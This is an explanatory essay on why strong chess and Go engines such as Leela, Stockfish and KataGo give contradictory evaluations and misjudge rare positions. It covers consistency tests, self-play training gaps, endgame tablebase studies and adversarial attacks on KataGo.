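A chess player treats a position and its mirror image as the same problem, but a neural network receives them as two different sets of numbers. AlphaZero's training never compares its evaluations of the two, so what the network learns from one carries over to the other only to the extent that it has learned to process both in the same way. Players also castle more often on the side where the king starts closer to its rook, so the training data contains many more attacks on a king in that corner than in the other. Unless designers build the symmetry into the network or train it with mirrored positions, nothing ensures that the two evaluations agree.

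The single-node results support the idea that many contradictions start in the network. With one node, Leela relies on its network and does not look ahead. Its evaluations before and after the recommended move differed by more than 0.1 in 32.9 per cent of positions and by more than 0.5 in 3.2 per cent. Searching 400 nodes removed most of these contradictions, reducing the figures to 2.6 and 0.03 per cent.

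Colour swaps caused far fewer failures, probably because of the form of the input. AlphaZero's network always receives the board from the side of the player to move, with that player's pieces in one set of layers and the opponent's in another. Swapping the colours leaves this input almost unchanged, so the two valuations are unlikely to differ much. Leela reports its scores from the mover's side, which is consistent with this explanation but does not show how its network receives the board. The results for Stockfish are also consistent with it. The valuations from Stockfish's neural-network version differed by more than 0.05 in 25.0 per cent of colour swaps, nearly the same as the 25.6 per cent for recommended moves, so not every engine does well on the colour-swap check.

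If a position and its colour-swapped version gave Leela identical inputs, it should have passed almost without exception, but about 1,600 colour swaps still changed its valuation by more than 0.05. AlphaZero's input separately records the colour of the player to move, and a similar entry in Leela's input could explain some of these cases. The low failure rate is weak evidence that Leela learned from its games that colour doesn't matter, because the input format may account for most of its consistency.

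The high rate for pawnless boards probably has a second cause. Leela learned from games, where eight pieces rarely stand on random squares with no pawns on the board. Its training data included few such positions in any orientation, so the check measures both inconsistency and lack of training data.

Language models, which receive positions as text, are much less consistent on rotated boards. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models to evaluate 500 pairs of pawnless positions, with one position in each pair rotated by 180 degrees. They kept only pairs on which Stockfish's two evaluations differed by at most 80 centipawns. Even the best model's two evaluations were within 300 centipawns (three pawns) of each other in only 10.6 per cent of the pairs. The models often wrongly declared the rotated positions illegal. On four other transformations combined, GPT-5.1 was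 the most consistent model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluations were closest to Stockfish's.

### How far more search helps

Fluri and colleagues repeated the check on recommended moves with different amounts of search. Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, cut the share of differences above 0.05 by a factor of 3, from 19.5 to 6.5 per cent. The share of larger differences fell more, by a factor of up to 6.6.

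Each doubling of the number of nodes searched removed a roughly constant proportion of the failures. At the rates above, halving the failures takes between 2.1 and 3.7 times as many nodes. If the trend continued, a hundredfold reduction would take between about 160 and 6,100 times as many. Leela could do some of this extra searching in a real game, since 400 nodes are very few. AlphaZero examined 150 times that many positions every second in its matches.

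Failures become rarer when the engine searches more, but a tester can also look for them in a more targeted way. For the board transformations, Fluri and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates through selection and random change. It starts with 1,000 random pawnless positions and scores each by how much Leela's evaluation changes when the board is rotated by 180 degrees. It preferentially selects the positions with the largest changes, combines pairs of them by exchanging pieces, and makes small changes to the results, such as moving a piece to a neighbouring square. It restarts with a new population after at most 20 generations and stops once it has examined 50,000 positions.

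With Leela at 1,600 nodes, this procedure found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling of the same number of positions. In one of two runs it found a difference above 1, larger than any in the random sample. The gain suggests that failures cluster, because selection would help little if a small change to a failing position usually removed the failure. Kasparov's plan of steering AlphaZero towards positions it misjudges also depends on such clusters. But a genetic algorithm can place pieces anywhere, while a player has to reach the position through legal moves against an opponent trying to win.

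### Stockfish fails for a different reason

These contradictions have sources other than learning from data. Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish 15.1, which could evaluate positions with either a neural network or an older, hand-written function. They gave the neural-network version about 81,000 nodes and the hand-written version about 4.1 million, enough for each to match Leela's strength at 400 nodes.

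Differences above 0.5 occurred in 0.8 to 1.8 per cent of positions with the neural network, depending on the check, and in 0.2 to 0.4 per cent with the hand-written function. These figures exaggerate the gap between Stockfish and Leela, because Stockfish rates a win or loss as certain much sooner, which makes disagreements look larger after conversion to Leela's scale. The amount of search mattered more than the type of evaluation. Limiting the hand-written version to 81,000 nodes raised the rate of large differences on transformed boards from 0.4 to 6.9 per cent.

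*Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) traced many of Stockfish's contradictions to the order in which it searches moves. Stockfish skips a line of play once it has established that the line cannot improve on what it has already found, so the lines it skips depend on which ones it searches first. Reflecting the board changes the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves, so its searches of the original and reflected positions follow different lines and may arrive at different values.

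To test this explanation, they altered the program so that it listed the moves of a position and its reflection in matching order. In random positions searched to a depth of 10 single moves, this eliminated 95.4 per cent of the differences. At depth 20, where differences were usually smaller or absent, it eliminated only 10 per cent of those that remained. Some of the largest differences came from positions where Stockfish found a checkmate on one board and missed it on the other.

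Martin and colleagues repeated a 2023 study by Méndez and colleagues, who had reported many contradictions at depth 10. They reproduced those results but considered the depth too low, as did the four titled players they interviewed. They searched 21,000 positions from online games to depth 20, and violations under left-right reflection nearly disappeared once they allowed a difference of more than 30 centipawns. They also let Stockfish search 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and in every case the contradictions stopped beyond some depth.

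One position from a game by Magnus Carlsen shows how much the result can depend on search depth. At depth 20, Stockfish 15 put White 0.66 pawns ahead. With the colours swapped, it should have put Black ahead by the same amount, but it put Black 2.17 pawns ahead. From depth 25 onwards, the two evaluations agreed within the researchers' tolerance.

Martin and colleagues conclude that the effect of move order is a feature of Stockfish, not a bug, because matching the order would take computing time without making the engine stronger. That is a reasonable decision for an engine built to win games, but at least one of the two evaluations is still wrong, which matters to anyone who relies on a single one. The move-order explanation does not directly apply to Leela, whose network produces many contradictions before any search takes place.

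### Meaningless moves in Go

Two contradictory evaluations do not always lead to a bad move, because an engine may prefer the same move under both. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, therefore examined the moves themselves in Go, a game in which players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and can capture groups of enemy stones. They added one or two "meaningless" stones to a position and checked whether a strong program then made a mistake that a beginner could recognise.

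A stone counts as meaningless if it helps the player who placed it no more than passing would have done. More exactly,

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ η,

where V is the chance of winning, s is the original position, s′ is the position with the extra stone and the same player to move, and η is a small tolerance. Lan and colleagues estimated V with a program that ran 800 simulations per position. Their test thus relies on a stronger player as a stand-in for the truth, which Fluri and colleagues' chess checks do not need. To make the comparison easy for people, they placed the stones only inside territory that one side already controlled, where an extra stone is usually wasted.

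In one example, KataGo, a widely used program of AlphaZero's type, was playing Black and correctly chose a move that captured a group of white stones. After the researchers added two meaningless stones elsewhere, KataGo instead saved four of its own stones, which gained much less. Its network now gave the correct move such a low probability that the search still had not found the move's value after 50 simulations. Search can correct an error like this only if it explores the move that the network rated as unlikely.

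Lan and colleagues could induce a losing move from KataGo, at 50 simulations, by adding two stones to a position in 58 per cent of the self-play games they tried. They succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against networks without search. Amateur players judged that 90 per cent of the examples they reviewed contained an obviously inferior move. The 58 per cent is the share of games in which a program found at least one failure after searching through many positions and many places for the stones, not the share of positions in which KataGo fails. More simulations generally made failures harder to find.

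### Rare errors in very strong engines

One could reply that Leela's large contradictions are rare and that engines beat every human anyway. One chess player went further in a comment on the LessWrong post *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, in which the researchers presented their chess results. He doubted that Leela played above human level with so few nodes. In response, the researchers roughly estimated the Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, of a 2021 version at 3000 with 100 nodes and 3300 with 1,000. For comparison, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) gives Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, a rating of 2839 in September 2025. The commenter then largely withdrew his objection. He also reported that his own copy of Leela found the winning move in both versions of one mirrored example after about 12,000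 nodes, a few seconds of search on his computer.

So the reply is right about strength, and the contradictions occurred at a level of play that was probably superhuman. Winning games requires good moves on average, and a large error in a rare position hardly affects the average. Suppose Leela has 40 middlegame positions of its own in a game, and 0.03 per cent of them, the rate found in the master games, produce a difference above 0.5 after its recommended move. That is about one such position in every 80 games. Many of these would do no harm, either because every other move was worse or because the opponent also missed the refutation. At 3,200 nodes, the same calculation gives fewer than one in 250 games.

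This estimate assumes that nobody selects the positions. A user who asks an engine about one particular position can't rely on the average, and an opponent who knows which positions the engine tends to misjudge can try to steer the game toward them. That makes Kasparov's third claim, that an opponent can exploit the weakness, more plausible. The chess experiments don't confirm it, though, because none of them has an opponent try this.

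The check on recommended moves could test his point about the bishop more directly. Suppose an engine overrates a bishop stuck behind its own pawns because its network does not distinguish blocked positions from open ones. As the game continues with moves the engine chooses and the bishop achieves nothing, the evaluation for the bishop's side should gradually fall. A tester could follow many positions with a bishop against a knight and see whether evaluations for the bishop's side fall more than they rise. Fluri and colleagues reported absolute differences, which do not show whether evaluations rose or fell. Like a comparison with self-play results, this check would miss an error that comes from the engine's own poor play with knights.

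## Why rare positions stay badly valued

A program that learns by self-play generates its own training examples. If it underrates a good move, it rarely plays that move, so few games show that the rating is wrong. Tests on endgames with known results suggest that even very strong programs have such gaps. Without search, Leela Chess Zero's neural network erred more often on kinds of endgame position with few examples, including some easy ones. A short search corrected most of these errors, but not all.

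### Moves that the program rarely tries

During AlphaZero's self-play, the network's policy output gives each legal move a probability, called its prior, which guides the search. The program then plays one of the moves the search examined most, so a position enters the training data only if the program's own moves lead to it.

Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022), in *Chess AI*, give the rule that the search follows. In a position s, it examines the move a with the highest value of

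Q(s,a) + C · P(s,a) · √N / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q(s,a) is the average evaluation of the positions the search has examined so far after the move, and P(s,a) is the move's prior. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has visited the move, and N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position. C sets the weight of the second term and grows slowly during the search. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits.

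Suppose C is 1.25 and the search runs 800 simulations, as in AlphaZero's training. The best-looking move has a value of +0.10. Another move has a prior of 1 per cent, and the single position examined after it had a value of −0.30. At the end of the search, this move's bonus is 1.25 × 0.01 × √800 / 2, or about 0.18. Its total of −0.12 is still below +0.10, so the search never returns to it. The search would need more than 4,000 simulations to visit it again.

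The next network learns to predict how the search divided its visits. One visit in 800 is 0.125 per cent, so training pushes the move's prior down from 1 per cent towards that figure. This saves effort if the move is bad, but if the move wins, the program has discarded it because of one evaluation by its own network.

The program does play the moves it overrates. If the network values the position after a move at +0.9 but the games keep ending in draws, training pulls the value down. Self-play is therefore much better at finding overrated moves than underrated ones.

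This matters for Kasparov's claim about the bishop. A program that overrates bishops will seek out positions with a bishop against a knight, and in common positions the results should correct the value. But if the knight's best plan begins with a move the network rates as poor, neither side tries it, and the results keep supporting the high value. An outside opponent who played that move could exploit the error, much as opponents have beaten strong Go programs with an unusual strategy.

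### AlphaZero's safeguards and their limits

AlphaZero's designers added some randomness to make its games more varied. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) lists the settings for a training run of a million steps.

For each side's first fifteen moves, the program chooses at random, favouring moves that got more visits in its search. After that it always plays the most visited move. This gives openings some variety, but endgames usually begin much later. An underrated endgame move therefore has to get more visits than every other move before the program plays it.

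The program also adds random noise to 25 per cent of the priors, which can affect the search at any stage of the game. In the example above, noise that tripled the prior to 3 per cent would give the move a second visit. If that visit also returned −0.30, the move would not get a third. Noise helps when one more visit is enough to reveal a good move, but much less when the network also misjudges the positions that follow.

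Resignation removes some positions from the data. In 80 per cent of games, a player resigns when its expected score falls to 5 per cent or less, which corresponds to a value of −0.9. The program plays the other 20 per cent to the end, so most of the very one-sided endings in the training data must come from these games.

Resignation can also record a false result. Suppose that an ending is drawn but the network values it at −0.95 for the defender. In 80 per cent of games the defender resigns, and the game counts as a loss. In the rest it plays on and draws. The average result is

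0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = −0.8,

although the true value is 0. The error need not last, however. Once the network has learned the value −0.8, the defender's expected score is 10 per cent, so it stops resigning and later games give the true result. This works if the ending comes up often enough and if the network can tell it apart from similar endings that really are lost. A rare ending may meet neither condition.

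The network also learns only from the latest million positions, which limits how long a rare example remains available. If one in ten million positions in the games is of a certain kind, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that the stored million contain an example at any given moment. Each training step uses 4,096 positions, so over a million steps the network would train on that kind of position about 400 times out of 4.1 billion. In between, it would keep adjusting the same parameters to fit other positions.

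### Rarity and error in a solved game

In Connect Four, players drop discs into an upright grid and try to line up four. The game is simple enough for a program to calculate the true result of a position. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) used the game to compare how often AlphaZero-type programs encountered a position with how accurately they valued it.

They ranked the positions from most to least common and found that the frequency of the position at rank n was roughly proportional to 1/n^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0 for the games and programs they studied. If α is 1, the thousandth most common position occurs a thousandth as often as the most common one. Random play gave a similar pattern, so the pattern probably comes mainly from the structure of the game. Many games share a few early positions, and the number of possible positions multiplies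 with each move.

The networks' squared error against the true values tended to rise as positions became rarer. Yet an ordinary calculation took less time for rarer positions, because they usually came later in the game and left fewer possible continuations. Larger networks made smaller errors.

Late positions differ from early ones in more than their frequency, so this result does not prove that rarity caused the errors. Neumann and Gros also describe a more direct experiment, in which Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained chess networks on positions from human games, either keeping the natural frequencies or sampling all positions equally. Equal sampling gave better results on chess puzzles.

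### Leela against perfect play

AlphaZero-type programs must make mistakes somewhere. As Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, both White and Black win some of their self-play games, whereas two perfect players would always get the same result from the starting position. Endgame tablebases can reveal some of these mistakes because they give the result with best play for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, and show which moves preserve it.

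In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela on endings with three and four pieces. They used only positions where the choice of move could change the result, which left about 20.6 million with four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. In a thesis with the same title, Haque (2021) also tested Leela on about 831,000 positions with a king, queen and rook against a king and queen. The table gives the share of positions in which Leela made a mistake.

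| Simulations per move | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 0.0092% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0% | 0.0034% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0% | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0% | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

With 1,600 simulations, the network still made 89 mistakes in the 20.6 million four-piece positions. Even without search, training had greatly reduced mistakes. An early network, after 60 updates from random play, chose wrongly in 10 per cent of these positions. The five-piece column covers a single ending that Haque chose partly for its difficulty, so it may exaggerate how quickly errors increase with the number of pieces.

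To examine the effect of rarity, Haque and colleagues grouped positions by "decision depth". This is the number of plies to checkmate in a won position or, in a drawn position, the number of plies to checkmate after the losing move that holds out longest. Without search, the network made more mistakes at depths with few positions, even when the checkmate was close and the choice was easy. With 400 simulations, this relationship disappeared. In queen-against-rook endings, the remaining mistakes all came at greater depths. The network seems to misjudge kinds of position that have few examples, while a short search can miss decisive moves that are too far ahead.

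This is only indirect evidence about training, because the positions counted come from a tablebase, not from Leela's self-play. Haque leaves a count of the training positions to future work.

Correcting a network's mistake can take a lot of search. Suppose White has a king on c4 and a pawn on c7, one step from promotion, and Black has a king on a5 and a rook on b4, which gives check. White wins by moving the king to d3 or d5, but only draws by moving it to c3. Leela's network gave the move to c3 both the highest prior and the highest value, +0.91 against +0.85 for the move to d3. The search settled on a winning move only after about 12,000 simulations. Leela uses only 800 per move in training, so this network would choose the drawing move if the position arose in self-play. The resulting draws would gradually lower that move's value, but only if the position arose often enough.

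Search can also make a choice worse. In one five-piece position, the network's first choice was a winning move, but after 36 simulations a drawing move had the best average. The search took about 80,000 simulations to settle on a winning move again. The network had overrated the positions after the drawing moves, and averaging more of them did not remove the error. But a distant win is not always hard to find. In the position with the longest win in this ending, 131 plies from checkmate, Leela chose a winning move at once and kept to it.

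In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller tested more endings with Stockfish 15.1 and a later version of Leela. The table shows some of the engines' error rates without search. Each side has a king in addition to the pieces listed.

| Ending | Result with best play | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against nothing | Win | 0.1% | 0.96% |
| Queen and rook against pawn | Win | 0.26% | 1.14% |
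| Queen against rook | Draw | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn | Win | 4.34% | 3.36% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn | Draw | 7.5% | 3.55% |

The first row is an ending that beginners learn early. Some of the failures in the second row are also surprising. In 87 per cent of Stockfish's mistakes there, White was attacking Black's last pawn, which people would usually just capture. White was attacking that pawn in 57.5 per cent of the positions that Stockfish played correctly.

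Leela did worse than Stockfish in the most one-sided endings. This could be because its training data lacked examples of them, since self-play games often end in resignation before such endings arise. Sadmine and colleagues did not test this explanation, and Leela's resignation settings may differ from AlphaZero's.

The comparison between the two engines is not entirely fair, because the researchers set Stockfish to a rating of 2850, well below its full strength, which may have added to its errors. The error rates are also specific to the networks tested. The strong network in the earlier study made no mistakes with a queen against a bare king. When the researchers allowed 400 nodes of search in four of the endings, both engines made far fewer mistakes.

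Search was less effective in Go. Haque, Husna and colleagues tested KataGo on endgames that a mathematical method can solve exactly. KataGo played White against the exact solver in 120 positions that White could win by half a point with perfect play. With KataGo searching 100 nodes per move, it lost 11 times. In one position, it had still not chosen the only winning move after 200,000 nodes, and it estimated its chance of winning at 30 to 34 per cent.

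### A bishop of the wrong colour

Some drawn positions look like easy wins if you only count pieces. In one such draw, White has a king on b6, a bishop on e3 and a pawn on a6, while Black has only a king on a8. White is 4.33 pawns ahead by the piece values from AlphaZero's games.

The pawn would promote on a8, a light square, and the bishop can move only on dark squares, so it can never attack the black king in the corner. If it is Black's turn, the king moves to b8. White can check it by advancing the pawn to a7, but the king goes back to a8. Black now has no safe square, so White must either allow stalemate, which is a draw, or move its own king back, which frees b7. The black king then moves between b7 and a8, and White still cannot drive it from the corner. If White leaves the pawn on a6, the black king moves back and forth between a8 and b8.

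With the same pieces but the bishop on d3, a light square, White wins. After the same pawn check, the king returns to a8 and the bishop moves to e4, giving checkmate.

Lichess' *Two Chances to Prove that You are Actually Smarter than Stockfish!* reports that Stockfish gave White +4.1 in a drawn ending of this type, about the general value of a bishop and a pawn. In a related drawn position, Stockfish put Black 1.7 pawns ahead. The article does not give the Stockfish version or search depth, so these figures show that the error can occur, but not how common it is.

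Search may help little here because White can keep moving the king and bishop without losing anything. Nearly every line the engine examines ends with White still a bishop and a pawn ahead, so the evaluation stays high. The fifty-move rule allows a draw after each player has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but that is 100 plies away, often too far for the search to reach.

An engine would be wrong to treat every such ending as a draw. The Lichess writer once won one as Black because White's king stepped the wrong way and could not get back to the corner. The correct value depends on the pawn's file, the bishop's colour and whether the defending king can reach the corner in time. A network has to learn how these features combine, and self-play may offer few examples.

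### Plaskett's puzzle

Gijs van Breukelen composed this puzzle in 1970, and the grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to other players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. Several of the world's best failed to solve it before the former world champion Mikhail Tal did. White is behind in material but can force checkmate. The solution begins with a knight check on f6. White later gives up the knight and a newly promoted queen, and ends with only a king, a bishop and a pawn.

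The original version has a flaw that lets Black avoid the checkmate, although White still wins. Maharaj and colleagues tested Stockfish 14 on both this version and a corrected one. In the original, at a search depth of 30, Stockfish rated White 3.62 pawns behind and did not have the winning move among its top five. At depth 39, it rated White 5.44 pawns ahead. In the corrected version, it found the forced checkmate at about depth 40, after examining nearly 1.9 billion positions. The corrected version took about 24 minutes on an ordinary processor, according to the study's 2021 preprint.

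Leela did not solve the corrected version after searching 60 million nodes. Leela searches far fewer positions per second than Stockfish, so the researchers compared each engine's search allowance with its allowance in a computer championship. By that measure, Leela had about 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish.

The winning move had a prior of 7.4 per cent but received only 0.36 per cent of the search, about 216,000 nodes. A knight capture on e3 had a prior of 15.75 per cent and received 92 per cent. When the researchers played the winning move for Leela, it found the checkmate after about 5.5 million nodes, whereas Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same position. Leela could solve the rest of the puzzle, but it had given the first move only about a twenty-fifth of the search needed. If the move's share had stayed at 0.36 per cent, Leela would have needed to search roughly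 1.5 billion nodes in total.

The low prior only partly explains the failure. The positions after the winning move also look lost until the search reaches the checkmate, so the move's average value stayed low. Unlike AlphaZero, Leela also predicts how many moves remain. Maharaj and colleagues suggest that once every move seemed to lose, this prediction steered the search towards the capture on e3, which was expected to lead to the longest game. Composers design such puzzles to defeat ordinary judgment, so one failure is weak evidence of how often Leela would go wrong in a game.

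### Which of these failures remain

Stockfish and Leela can both avoid errors in small endings by using tablebases. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, by revoof, announced the first free set for all positions with up to seven pieces. With the full set, an engine can look up the correct result for every chess ending tested above, including those with the wrong-coloured bishop. The network may still misjudge these endings, and the tables do not cover similar positions with eight or more pieces.

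Older-style engines had found the first move of Plaskett's puzzle before the Stockfish 14 test. Users in the TalkChess thread *Plaskett's Chess Puzzle Solved in ~15 minutes* reported in 2020 that the engine Black Diamond found it, in one case after just over three minutes. Leela failed in the 2022 study, but its current networks may do better.

An engine can become stronger without closing a particular gap in its knowledge. The Stockfish project reports that version 18, released in 2026, gains up to 46 Elo points over version 17, but rare positions have little effect on such a rating. In the TalkChess thread *Stockfish TI is coming*, one user found a development version from November 2025 clearly better at puzzles than Stockfish 17.1, but posted an exception, a checkmate in five moves that the older version had solved in 100 seconds.

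Gaps may also pass from one engine to another. In its announcement of version 17, the Stockfish project describes Leela's open data as essential for training its own networks. If Leela's games rarely contain some kind of position, Stockfish's networks may also be trained on few examples of it, although Stockfish's faster search may find the right move anyway.

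## How many games it takes to correct a wrong value

Kasparov told Lex Fridman that AlphaZero would need hundreds of thousands of games to correct a weakness that an opponent had exposed. By a simple calculation, about 700 results can reveal that the program overrates a bishop by a third of a pawn, if every game reaches the position in question. If that kind of position arises once in a thousand games, getting those results takes about 700,000 games of ordinary play. The best practical test comes from Go, where the developers of KataGo taught it to withstand a trick that had beaten it, probably with a few thousand special games, but new versions of the trick then beat it again.

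### How many results reveal an error

A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If a program predicts an average of 0.53 points for the side with a blocked bishop, and the true average is 0.50, the error, d, is 0.03.

Single results vary far more than this, so a few games reveal nothing. If s is the standard deviation of a single result, the average of n games has a standard error of s/√n. It falls within two standard errors of the true average about 95 per cent of the time. The error therefore stands out from chance once d is at least 2s/√n, which gives

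n = (2s/d)².

Between equal players who never draw, s is 0.5, and it falls as draws become more common. If 36 per cent of games are drawn, s is 0.4 and n is (0.8/0.03)², or about 710.

The 710 games are a minimum, because the measured difference varies and has only an even chance of exceeding two standard errors after that many. Playing four times as many games, about 2,840, raises that chance to about 98 per cent.

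Whether 0.03 is a sensible figure depends on how many points a fraction of a pawn is worth. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, use a formula from the chess site Lichess:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c)),

where c is the advantage in centipawns. They call the result a win percentage, but it is 50 per cent for an even position, so it works as an expected score. By this formula, 33 centipawns raise the expected score from 0.50 to 0.53.

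The next table varies both assumptions. The lower value of s comes from an example in the Stockfish documentation, a match between two engines with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws.

| Excess value of the bishop | Error in expected score | Games needed, s = 0.4 | Games needed, s = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 pawns | 0.009 | 7,550 | 2,080 |
| 0.33 pawns | 0.03 | 710 | 196 |
| 0.5 pawns | 0.046 | 304 | 84 |
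| 1 pawn | 0.091 | 77 | 21 |

Strong engines draw so often that the Lichess formula may not suit them. On Stockfish's scale, an advantage of one pawn means a 50 per cent chance of winning, and an evaluation of zero means an almost certain draw. A player who is a pawn ahead and practically never loses would then score about 0.75, compared with 0.59 by the Lichess formula. Near zero, the formula may instead overstate the effect of a small advantage, because nearly every game is still drawn. If a third of a pawn changed the expected score by only 0.005, it would take about 7,100 games to detect the change, even with s at 0.21.

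The same formula agrees with engine developers' practice. The Stockfish project says that measuring small differences between top engines typically takes tens of thousands of games. For a difference of two Elo points, or about 0.003 points per game, the formula gives about 21,000 games when s is 0.21.

### Waiting for the position or forcing it

These figures count only games that reach the relevant kind of position. If one ordinary game in a thousand does, a program needs about 710,000 games to collect 710 useful results. If 710 results are needed, Kasparov's "hundreds of thousands" is right for any kind of position that arises between once in 140 games and once in 1,400.

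However, Kasparov was describing an opponent who knows the weakness and aims for it. In that case nearly every game reaches the position, and 710 games are enough. If the opponent wins most of these games, the error is also far larger than 0.03. If the program predicts an even result and loses nine games out of ten, a handful of games will show that something is wrong.

AlphaZero's original training also counts against the waiting version of the claim. It included 44 million games, so a kind of position that arises once in a thousand games would have come up about 44,000 times, or 62 times as often as the calculation requires. If AlphaZero still overrated the bishop in those positions, a shortage of results would probably not be the reason. More likely, the network could not tell these positions from others, or neither side in self-play found the moves that punish the error. More games of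 the same kind would not help much in either case.

### Why a network may need more games, or fewer

The calculation describes a statistician who keeps a separate tally for one kind of position. A network instead adjusts millions of parameters a little at a time, and the size of each adjustment affects how fast it learns.

A much simpler learner can illustrate this. It keeps one estimate u of the average result, and after each game it moves u a fraction α of the way towards the result z:

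u ← u + α(z − u).

If α is large, every win or loss moves the estimate a lot. To keep these random swings to about 0.015, half the error in the example, α must be about 0.0028. Each game then removes 0.28 per cent of the remaining error on average, so it takes about 820 games to remove 90 per cent of the original error, close to the statistician's 710. If α is a tenth as large, it takes about 8,200 games.

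Networks also use the same parameters for many kinds of position, so lowering the value of a blocked bishop can lower the value of a good one. Later training on ordinary games may also undo the change. Developers therefore mix the new examples with ordinary games and update the parameters in small steps, both of which slow the correction.

Stored games can also slow the correction, because they include results from games the program played before it was corrected. A small store, however, may hold too few relevant games. The million positions that AlphaZero kept in its later run come from about 10,000 games. A position that arises in one game in a thousand would appear in about ten of them, so the network never has 710 such games available at once.

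Generalisation can reduce the number of games needed. A bishop behind blocked pawns on one side of the board resembles a similarly blocked bishop on the other, and a network that represents what the two positions have in common can learn about both from either. If the network misjudges ten kinds of position in the same way and treats them alike, each may need only a tenth of the examples. The attacks on KataGo provide the most detailed evidence on whether networks generalise like this.

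### The circular groups in Go

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. The opponent captures the group by filling all of them. Occasionally a group forms a closed loop, usually with some enemy stones inside. KataGo often treated its own looped groups as safe when the opponent was about to capture them.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found the weakness by training a second program to attack a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacking program learned only from its own moves in these games. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

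The attacker won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is well above the level of the best human players. Even when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, the attacker won 72 per cent of 50 games. The attacker wasn't good at Go in general, and one of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it.

In a typical game the attacker plays poorly from the start and leaves some lost-looking stones in a corner. KataGo surrounds them with a loop of its own stones, and the attacker slowly surrounds the loop. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate often falls sharply only one move before the attacker captures the loop, although a beginner could have saved those stones several moves earlier.

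Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the games and learned to use the method without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and he won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. For Go, this is good evidence for Kasparov's third claim, that an opponent who knows of an error can reach it and win. It is also close to the combination of computer and human helper that Kasparov had in mind.

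David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a loop, the information returns to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties repeatedly. This remains a hypothesis, but Wang and colleagues found that the loop itself matters. When they broke the loop by changing the colour of one stone, without changing the best move or the safety of any group, many versions of KataGo evaluated the position very differently. Fluri and colleagues ran the same kind of consistency check on Leela.

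### Thousands of games against a known attack

In December 2022 Wu spent several hours preparing positions with circular groups. He included pairs in which the same group had different numbers of liberties, so that the network would have to learn what made the group safe. KataGo's training run then started about 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from these positions.

By May 2023 the original attacker's win rate against KataGo without search had fallen from 100 to 5.9 per cent, and it lost all 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 simulations.

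Wang and colleagues do not report how many special games this took, but the names of the network files record the amount of training data, which allows a rough estimate. The run added about 266 million positions between the two dates. If an average game supplies 50 to 100 positions, the run added 2.7 to 5.3 million games, and 0.08 per cent of them, or about 2,100 to 4,300, were special games. The network learned to beat this attacker even though ordinary games outnumbered the special ones by more than a thousand to one.

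A second case gives a similar figure. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained the 2022 version of KataGo against the attacker in 18 per cent of its games and against itself in the rest. Its win rate stopped improving after 16 million training steps. KataGo trains for about four steps per new position, so 16 million steps correspond to around 4 million new positions. Roughly a tenth of these came from games against the attacker, which is some 2,700 games at about 150 positions per game.

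The store of old data held 68 million positions at the start, so the new positions made up only about 6 per cent of it by the end of those 16 million steps. If the program sampled the store evenly, it had trained on positions from the attacker's games only about 50,000 times. Tseng and colleagues also had to cut the learning rate to a tenth of its usual value, because at the usual rate the network at first became much weaker.

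Both estimates depend on the assumed number of positions per game and could easily be off by a factor of two or three. Even so, they are far below hundreds of thousands of games. They are also above the handful of results a statistician would have needed to see that KataGo was losing, as one would expect of a network that learns in small steps and has to keep the rest of its skill.

### New versions of the attack

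When Wang and colleagues continued training their attacker against the improved KataGo, the attacker began to win again, still by capturing a circular group, so the correction was much narrower than it had looked. KataGo's developers kept adding training positions, including some in February 2024 from two newer attackers by Tseng and colleagues. The table lists the main defences and attacks in order.

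| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's simulations per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, five months of special games | Original | 1,600 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Original after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, one year of special games | Second retrained version | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with positions from that version added | Second retrained version | 4,096 | 3% |
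| May 2024 | Third retrained version | 4,096 | 75% |

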